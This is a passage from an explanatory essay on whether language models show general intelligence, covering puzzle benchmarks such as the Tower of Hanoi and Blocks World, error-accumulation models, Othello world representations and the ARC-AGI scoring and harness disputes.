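Roitblat's best illustration is the mutilated chessboard, which has two opposite corners removed. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try arrangements one by one, but even the complete board has more than 12 million. Or it could use the fact that each domino covers one black and one red square. The missing corners were both red, which leaves 32 black squares and 30 red ones, so the dominoes can't cover the board. This second method also works immediately on a board of any size. Roitblat thought current models could repeat such insights from their training data but could not find a new one for a problem with no known answer.

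That prediction now looks wrong. OpenAI reports that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Both claims come from the models' developers, and a model might sometimes reach a solution through a huge amount of trial and error. But these problems had no known solutions for a model to copy.

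Mollick's trials are relevant to the rest of the objection. In the research task, he let Fable choose the question, the data and the methods, and these choices are much of the work that Roitblat says people do for the machine. Fable made them surprisingly well, but Mollick still had to tell it when its work was boring or too long. People had therefore done some of the machine's work in advance and were still doing the rest.

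### Minds without bodies

Most of these definitions leave out physical skill. Mollick's does so explicitly, and none of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list involves moving anything. Mitchell counts the belief that intelligence is all in the brain as another of her four fallacies. She cites research suggesting that people's concepts, including abstract ones, depend on the body's experience of moving, seeing and feeling, so a machine may not be able to acquire human-level understanding from text alone.

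One issue is whether physical tasks belong in a test of general intelligence. If general intelligence means handling a wide range of tasks, it's hard to justify leaving out cooking, nursing and plumbing just because computers are bad at them. But people with severe paralysis have general intelligence, so physical skill can't be a requirement.

The other issue is whether a model without a body must lack something in its thinking. The evidence is thin but increasingly suggests that it does not. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it never explicitly trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. If outside researchers confirm this, a network without a body will have learned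 a good deal about physical action from recorded data. It would still be far from making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. LeCun's objection to learning from text applies less strongly to a model that works from camera images.

### Is there a line from narrow to general?

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, which underlies most of this debate and holds that machines start out narrow, reach human-level general intelligence and then become superintelligent. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by the goals a system can achieve across a range of environments, but they see no natural way to weight the goals and environments and add them up. They conclude that "there is no sharp break between the narrow and the general".

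On this view, people are narrow too: we are worse than dolphins at finding our way by echo, for example. Machines have a different design and history from ours, so we should expect them to have "strange intelligence", with brilliant results on some tasks and absurd errors on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

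If this is right, a sceptic can't dismiss a model for failing at something an eight-year-old can do, the kind of failure Walsh expected to find, and an enthusiast can't infer broad ability from a superb score in mathematics. The question "Is it AGI yet?" may also have no definite answer, because it assumes a clear threshold.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agree that general intelligence must be measured along many dimensions, but they insist on a real discontinuity between narrow and general systems. They argue that a narrow system trained on several tasks at once is still narrow, because its engineers had all those tasks in mind. This distinction is useful, but it can also be a matter of degree, since SIMA 2 completed some tasks in unfamiliar games and failed at many others.

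The lack of a single scale matters less for some comparisons than for others. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the table above, so it ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 and a person can't be ranked this way, because the person knows far less but remembers what happened last week. The common factor in benchmark scores also suggests that language models are easier to compare with each other. They differ mostly along one dimension, because companies build and improve them in similar ways. They can all improve along that dimension for years without getting closer to the human pattern of abilities.

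### What researchers think is missing

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a commercial incentive to announce AGI, but in February 2026 he said that it had not arrived and listed what was missing. Current systems can't learn continually from experience after their training ends. They can plan over short periods but not coherently over years. They are also inconsistent: they can win medals at the Mathematical Olympiad but still make mistakes in elementary arithmetic when a question is worded in a certain way.

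The first item scored zero in the table by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the third is what Mollick means by jaggedness. Hassabis has also described a test of originality that would train a system only on what physicists knew in 1911 and check whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would answer Roitblat's worry about answer keys, because the theory would not be in the training data, but the test would be far too hard for nearly all physicists.

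Supporters of the prototype claim can accept that these models are unfinished, as Hassabis's list shows. For them, the important question is whether the missing abilities can be added to the present design. Today's models will look like prototypes if continual learning needs only a better way of updating the weights. If it needs a different kind of network, they may look more like the expert systems of the 1980s, which were useful for years but did not lead to more general systems.

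The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers in March 2025. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. No one seems to have asked a comparable group the same question since.

The result is only weak evidence against the prototype claim. "Scaling up" means doing more of the same, and a prototype usually needs new parts as well as a larger size. Goddard's rocket would not have reached the moon if engineers had only built it bigger. Someone could believe that scaling won't be enough and still think that language models will form the core of the first AGI. The respondents also answered before most of the results in this section existed. Training on checkable answers had only just become common, and it isn't clear how many of them counted it as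 a current approach.

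## Language models on puzzles and small artificial worlds

An ordinary benchmark gives one score at one level of difficulty, so it reveals little about how a model performs as a task gets longer. A puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi is better for testing this because a researcher can add discs without changing the rules. If a model solves the puzzle with five discs and fails with ten, the two versions differ only in size and in how often they appear in the training text. A short program can also check every move and find the first mistake, so nobody has to judge the answers.

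### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used such puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. They ran each model 25 times at every puzzle size. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to near zero once the puzzle was large enough.

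| Puzzle | Task | Size at which models collapsed | Fewest moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs to another peg | from 7 or 8 discs | 127 or 255 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of counters by sliding and jumping | 4 counters of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents, leaving no actor with a rival agent unless their own is present | 3 pairs | 11 |
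| Blocks World | Rebuild two stacks of blocks as one | by 30 blocks | at least 45 |

Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. The number of moves was a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

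Most surprisingly, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes even when the prompt included an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The Tower of Hanoi result is strong evidence, because that algorithm determines every move. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because its algorithm was a trial-and-error search that involved trying every legal move and backing up from dead ends. A model following it would still have had most of the work to do.

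### Were the tests fair?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One complaint was that long solutions don't fit in the space a model has for its answer. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disc solution needs about 41,000 tokens, which is within the 64,000 that most of the models had, but a 13-disc solution needs 82,000.

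This was a fair criticism of the largest puzzles, and Apple's revised paper leaves out those with more than 12 discs. But it can't explain the collapse at eight discs, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and argues that models cut their answers short to avoid excessive length. Some models did write that they were stopping for this reason. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in an eight-disc puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50, which stopping early wouldn't explain.

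Lawsen's complaint about River Crossing was more damaging. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. The revised paper drops these cases and points out that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable case.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model had little trouble with three pairs, so Apple's result for three pairs reflected the particular models it tested. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle even for 100 pairs, but this version is easy because two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating these steps gets everyone across. The hardest versions had four or five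 pairs and a boat for three, which allow far fewer solutions.

The same researchers also tested whether the length of the answer caused the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together had trouble from four discs onwards, often moving discs back and forth without making progress.

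### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the programs worked, though he ran too few trials for reliable figures. He took this as evidence that the models understood the puzzle and had failed only at writing out tens of thousands of moves.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test reasoning, and compared a model using such tools to a student using software in an exam on doing integrals by hand. They also pointed out that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, which seems right, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. A correct program is therefore weak evidence that a model could work out a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

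There is little reason for a test of general intelligence to forbid tools, since people do long calculations on paper or with a computer, and knowing when to write a program is part of solving a problem. The more serious limitation is that a program helps only if someone can state the steps exactly. This is possible for moving discs in the Tower of Hanoi, but a program can't easily replace a long series of judgements about whether the clauses of a contract are consistent.

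Newer models still benefit a great deal from tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tests frontier models on circuit problems, which researchers can make harder by adding depth. The models still collapsed on the deepest circuits without tools, but their accuracy at each step was much more stable when they could run code.

### How small errors add up

A model's performance can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect solution is *p* raised to the number of moves.

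| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% | Success at 99.99% | Error rate for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% | 1 in 45 |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% | 1 in 370 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% | 1 in 47,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1 in 1.5 million |

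A model that makes one mistake in a hundred moves looks competent with five discs and incompetent with ten, although its accuracy on each move is the same. To have an even chance of solving the puzzle with twenty discs, it would need to make fewer than about 7 mistakes in 10 million moves.

This is a milder problem than combinatorial explosion, because a model with a tenth of the error rate can complete a task about ten times as long. In the Tower of Hanoi, that allows only about three more discs, since each disc roughly doubles the number of moves, but few ordinary tasks double in length with each added item.

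The assumption that errors are independent is too simple, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with 10, which shouldn't happen regularly if every move carries the same risk. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that the independent-error formula fits the results poorly, and they proposed another.

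In their model, a network makes small errors in attention, the mechanism by which it picks out the relevant parts of the text so far. These errors build up over a long text, and the network writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers: *r*, the amount of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to:

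accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

Here *c* is the length of the task. The table below compares the two formulas after setting both to give 50% accuracy at a length of 100.

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

The second curve stays almost flat and then drops, which looks more like a collapse, although nothing special happens at that point. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts and eight kinds of task, including a Tower of Hanoi with scrambled disc labels. The formula fitted well in nearly all cases but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. It worked when the prompt required one specific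 method.

A good fit shows that collapse on a long puzzle is poor evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. It also supports the view that the problem is one of engineering, because engineers have long made reliable systems from unreliable parts. But it doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, since a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many curves that start flat and then fall.

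### A million moves without a mistake

A system called MAKER applied this idea to the twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built it around GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that isn't trained to write long reasoning. It handled each move like this:

1. The system gives the model the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks for one move and the position that results.
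2. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more likely to be wrong.
3. It asks again, each time in a fresh session, until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next session.

Suppose a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance that the right answer wins is:

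1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

At 99.9% accuracy per answer, a system without voting has practically no chance of completing 1,048,575 moves correctly. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. In the actual experiment, MAKER made every move correctly. The slowest decision took 18 rounds of voting, but most took only three.

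Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into single moves themselves and chose what information each session would receive. They also supplied the strategy, which alternates between moving the smallest disc one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. These two rules determine every move, so a program of a few lines could follow them without a language model. The researchers say they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, and they note that models often produce this strategy themselves.

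MAKER is therefore good evidence that combining components can produce reliability, but little evidence that it produces breadth. Every session did the same kind of work, and somebody would have had to divide a different puzzle into steps before the system could start it. Programmers gave GPS similar help by writing its task environments.

Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the models chose how to break down the problem. Some sessions proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is a step towards a more general system, although schoolbooks already teach many ways to split up a multiplication.

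### Where voting fails

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a certain move right 40% of the time and usually makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead before choosing a move reduces its chance of choosing correctly to 23%, and requiring a ten-vote lead reduces it to under 2%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found moves like this in Checker Jumping. They gave several models the best strategy and asked for one move at a time, as in MAKER. The models almost never made a mistake on most moves, but on a few their error rate was above 50%, and more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. With voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 counters of each colour, 16% with 12, and none with 13. The puzzle with 13 of each colour takes only 195 moves, whereas MAKER had completed a million moves with a similar method.

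The failure rate also didn't rise steadily with puzzle size. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 counters of each colour, none with 15, and 96% with 16. Different models had trouble with different moves, so a mixed group of models might do better than copies of one model.

Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy is to have the model predict eight moves whenever its answers for the next move disagree. A wrong move often causes an obvious problem a few moves later, so the model has a chance to correct itself. The system then compares predictions that started from neighbouring positions. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 counters of each colour from zero to 76%. The experiment suggests that dividing a task into the smallest possible steps can remove information the model needs, so choosing the step size is a design problem. MAKER's designers could avoid that problem because nearly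 every move in the Tower of Hanoi is equally easy.

### The blocks world in disguise

*PlanBench* (2022) tests whether a model can work out which steps to take, whereas the puzzles above mostly test whether it can carry out many steps. Its tasks include a version of SHRDLU's blocks world. A model receives the starting position, the goal and the permitted actions, and must write a plan. In early tests, even GPT-4 failed most kinds of problem.

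The most revealing task was Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure as the ordinary blocks world but uses misleading names, so "attack" might mean picking up a block. The names don't affect a classical planning program, because it uses only the rules that connect the actions. A model that relies on memorized text about stacking blocks should do much worse.

Ordinary language models did much worse. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues reported that the best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and that these models had consistently done badly on the disguised ones. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved nearly all the plain problems but only 37.3% when random strings replaced the names, and it took almost two minutes on each of those. The planning program Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of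 a second each.

That gap has since nearly closed for at least one model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four PlanBench tasks, including the disguised blocks world. It covers both models that answer alone and a system that first translates the problem into PDDL, a formal language used by planning programs.

| Model | Average alone | Average with PDDL |
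|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 97% | about 97% |

Gemini 3 Flash's scores varied so little between tasks that it must have scored well above 90% on the disguised blocks world too. The stronger GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with PDDL. With PDDL, it got perfect scores on three tasks and over 90% on the fourth. So planning ability still differs a good deal between recent models.

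*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) makes the broader claim in its title, and its test problems include blocks worlds with 5 to 477 blocks. The 2024 results are therefore no longer a good reason to say that language models can't plan. However, Mystery Blocksworld has been public for years, so newer models may have trained on problems with the same misleading names. Problems with new random names would be a better test.

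The table also shows the effect of connecting a language model to formal planning tools, which is close to what the forum commenter had in mind. The tools raised the scores of the two weaker models by 15 points each. They added almost nothing to Gemini 3 Flash, which could already do the tasks without them, so on these tasks, at least, a better model made the tools unnecessary.

### A board inside the network

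Test scores don't show whether a model represents the world its text describes or has only learned which words tend to follow one another. Researchers can study this more easily in a small network trained on an artificial world, because they know exactly what the training data contains and what the correct representation would be.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and any opposing discs caught in a line between two of the player's own change colour. A move is legal only if it captures at least one disc. Four squares are filled at the start, which leaves 60 to play on.

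Their network, Othello-GPT, has the same basic design as a language model but a vocabulary of just 60 tokens, one for each of these squares. It was trained on lists of moves from games played at random and learned to predict a legal next move. The training included no information about the rules or the existence of a board.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it did so with high accuracy. This alone wouldn't prove that Othello-GPT uses the information, so they altered the internal activity as if one disc had changed colour. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is much better evidence that it uses a representation of the board.

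Neel Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the representation was simpler than it had first seemed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. This makes sense because the rules for a legal move are then the same on every turn.

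Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout, and found that the models had learned similar features. So the original result wasn't peculiar to one network, and it is evidence that predicting the next token can teach a model more than superficial patterns.

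### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

An experiment with planets gave a less encouraging result. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a similar network on the simulated movements of planets around their stars. They wanted to know whether it would get from accurate predictions of orbits, as Johannes Kepler did, to the law that explains them, as Isaac Newton did:

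F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

In Newton's law of gravitation, the force *F* between two bodies depends on their masses, *m₁* and *m₂*, the distance *r* between them, and a constant, *G*. The law matters for generality because it applies to orbits, falling apples and the tides, while Kepler's ellipses describe only orbits.

The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Vafa and colleagues then tested what it had learned by giving it a small amount of training on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. They call this an inductive bias probe, because the way a network generalises from a few examples shows which assumptions it already has. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples of forces to predict the rest.

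The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got complicated expressions that looked little like Newton's law and differed between sets of solar systems. The network had apparently learned to predict how orbits continue without learning what causes their shape.

The experiment was already fairly large, though more data might have helped. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the failure occurred with up to 20 billion tokens of training data and a network about the size of GPT-2. The follow-up looks for the answer in inductive biases, the assumptions that a network's design and training favour. If the right biases lead a network to Newton's law, the method is more promising than the first experiment suggested. But if researchers choose those biases because they already know the law, they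 are supplying some of the answer themselves.

### Why the results differ

Each network learned roughly what it needed to make its predictions. In Othello, a single move can change the colour of several discs, and a network can't reliably predict legal moves without keeping track of those changes. Planets move smoothly along ellipses, so a network that has seen part of an orbit can continue the curve without calculating any force.

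The tests also measured different things. Li and colleagues looked for the current state of the board, which is like knowing where the planets are, while Vafa and colleagues looked for a law and checked whether the network could use it for something new. The second test is harder to pass, and networks trained on Othello had trouble with it too. They tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, so they could treat two different boards as alike if both allowed the same moves. That is enough to predict legal moves, but not for tasks such as counting each player's discs.

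Both experiments used networks trained on one small world, so they don't show what a large language model has learned. Newton's law appears many times in such a model's training data, and the model can apply it to textbook problems. A subject whose underlying law nobody has written down yet is a harder case. Accurate predictions there would be useful, but the orbit experiment is a reason to test separately whether the model has found anything that carries over to other tasks.

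## ARC-AGI: puzzles built to measure general intelligence

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published a set of puzzles that test how well a system learns something new. The set is now called ARC-AGI-1 (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus). The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet later founded with Mike Knoop, has added two harder versions and runs competitions on them. The series is probably the most serious attempt at a test of general intelligence that systems from a dead-end research programme would fail.

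### Intelligence as efficient learning

In "On the Measure of Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the puzzles, Chollet objected to judging intelligence by skill. Developers can produce skill at almost any single task if they supply enough built-in knowledge or practice, as AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess against itself show. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks, but its central part is a ratio:

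efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from the ones the system learned from.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge the system had at the start.
- Experience is the relevant information it received while learning.

If two systems become equally good at the same task, but one had twice as much prior knowledge and experience in total, it gets half as much credit as the other. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't adjust for prior knowledge or experience, so a program could score well on it because its programmer had written in the solutions.

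Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so Chollet designed puzzles that roughly control them. A solver needs only very basic knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. Every puzzle has a new rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), similarly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

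### A puzzle and a game

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 × 30 cells. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives some typical rules, such as moving objects as if gravity were pulling them, or removing everything except the largest structure.

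Suppose the first grid in a puzzle's first pair has a large red shape on the left and two small blue ones on the right, and the second grid has only the red shape. The rule could be to keep the red shape, the leftmost one or the largest one. If a large blue shape on the right remains in the next pair, only the rule of keeping the largest shape fits both pairs. The solver has learned this rule from two examples, and it probably won't help with the next puzzle.

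ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles take more steps of reasoning. For example, a puzzle might include a key that assigns a colour to each number of holes, so the solver has to count the holes in each shape and then give the shape the matching colour. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve a version 2 puzzle.

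ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one called cd82, in which the player rotates a container and pours paint from it to match a target. The player has to work out what the controls do by trying them and seeing what changes, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to get there.

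The player has to discover the relevant objects, the moves and the goal, which removes one of the main weaknesses of toy problems. But the games are still very small, and each has a definite solution.

### How version 3 is scored

Scores on the first two versions are the percentage of puzzles solved. For version 3, the foundation also counts the actions taken and compares that number with how many people took. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered using a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each one, though a typical person might not solve them all.

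The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The formula for a level's score is:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. The table shows an imaginary game in which each level's weight equals its number.

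| Level | Baseline actions | System's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 16% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 15 and the last column to 3.67, so the system scores about 24% on this game even though it completed four of the five levels. In official tests, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so a system scores at least 4% on every level it completes.

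A system that beats the baseline on a level earns a small bonus, which can make up for inefficiency on other levels but not for unfinished ones. The system in the table could score at most 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%, however quickly it finished the first four levels. (The paper's text gives 115% as the highest possible score for a single level, but its formula allows 132%.)

The first version of the rule was stricter. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of the ten people, and there was no bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at the launch in March and 0.50% in the revised paper a month later.

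Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation is not counted, so a system can think for hours or simulate thousands of moves in its own code without losing points. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much experience of a game a system needs, but it leaves out how much computation the system uses.

### The scores

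When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%. In July, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and that its successor scored 7.8% three months later. He wrote that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year, meaning that their scores would be too close to the maximum to distinguish between them.

The table shows selected scores. The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the Standard harness figures, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December. In the last column, the model could also use its earlier reasoning when choosing its next move.

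| Date | Model | Version 2 | Version 3, Standard harness | Version 3, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | about 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95% (OpenAI's figure) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
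| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

A high score on version 2 does little to predict a model's score on version 3. According to ARC Prize, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 and 2.55% on version 3, and a recent DeepSeek model scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Stricter scoring accounts for part of the difference. But a system that completed every level within the action limit would score at least 4%, so Inkling must have left some levels unfinished. Its skill at the version 2 puzzles did not carry over well to the version 3 games, which have the same designers and require the same basic knowledge.

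### Two harnesses

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same hidden games. With the Standard harness, each turn goes like this:

1. The model receives the current board and the notes it chose to keep from earlier turns.
2. It reasons about the game, then replies with an action and any notes for later.
3. The harness carries out the action, keeps the notes and discards the rest of the reasoning.
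4. The next turn begins with the new board.

The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning after step 3 and makes it available on the next turn, in a form outsiders can't read. When the record gets too long, the provider's software compresses it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. Scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. The Next Web points out that the lowest Provider Adapter score, with reasoning effort set to "none", is 34 points higher than the best Standard score. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, probably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

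The Provider Adapter seems the better comparison with people, because those who set the baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A model on the Standard harness is more like a person playing with severe amnesia and a notebook. But the Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it, so it isn't obvious which harness is fairer.

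In the spring, ARC Prize excluded harnesses from its official scores because it wanted to measure the model, not the skill of whoever designed the software around it. OpenAI then complained that discarding the reasoning put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in response, Chollet still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Chollet's distinction is reasonable because a general memory setting contains no information about the games.

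### Model or architecture?

The harness and the model both improved the score, but the model made the bigger difference. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning raised its score from 7.8% to 38.3%, or about 30 points. Replacing Sol with Astra on the Standard harness raised the score by about 55 points. This comparison is rough because OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself and may have used different games.

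The architecture is also much simpler than anything OpenCog's developers had in mind. The Provider Adapter gives the model a better memory, but no planner or logic engine. Astra can write something like a planner itself when a task requires one. ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added one for combat and another to model the patrols. It compared its predictions with what happened on the board.

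Even without code, it developed a shorthand for its notes. In a game with coloured parts that change length, one note listed three steps: extend part 8 to length 3, shorten part 10 to length 2, then shorten part 8 to length 1.

OpenCog's team had to connect the system's parts by hand, whereas Astra wrote the parts it needed for each game. This is good evidence that one trained network can do much of the integration. It is weaker evidence about tasks outside such games, where the rules may change and no short program can model them.

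Specialised harnesses have a more mixed record. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. That seems too strong, since the game with the 97.1% score apparently wasn't one of the three the researchers had worked on. The harness seems to have carried over to some games but not others.

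The 2026 competition offers better evidence, because its final test used hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, the team's mid-year entry used a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python. So a small model with a suitable architecture can do well on unseen ARC games, but the team built the system for this one kind of game.

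### The claim of 99.95%

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reports an even more striking effect of architecture: Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%, scored 99.95% in their harness.

The two scores almost certainly come from different games. The official score is for the semi-private set. The Strands post doesn't name its set but mentions 25 games, the size of the public demonstration set. The other two sets, including the semi-private one, have 55 games each, and *Schema* (2026) notes that ARC Prize does not release them for general academic use.

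The public games are easier, and anyone can study them before building a harness. ARC Prize never puts public-set results on its official leaderboard. To show how little a perfect score on the public games can mean, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves. The 99.95% is therefore no evidence that Strands more than tripled Opus 5's ability to handle unfamiliar games.

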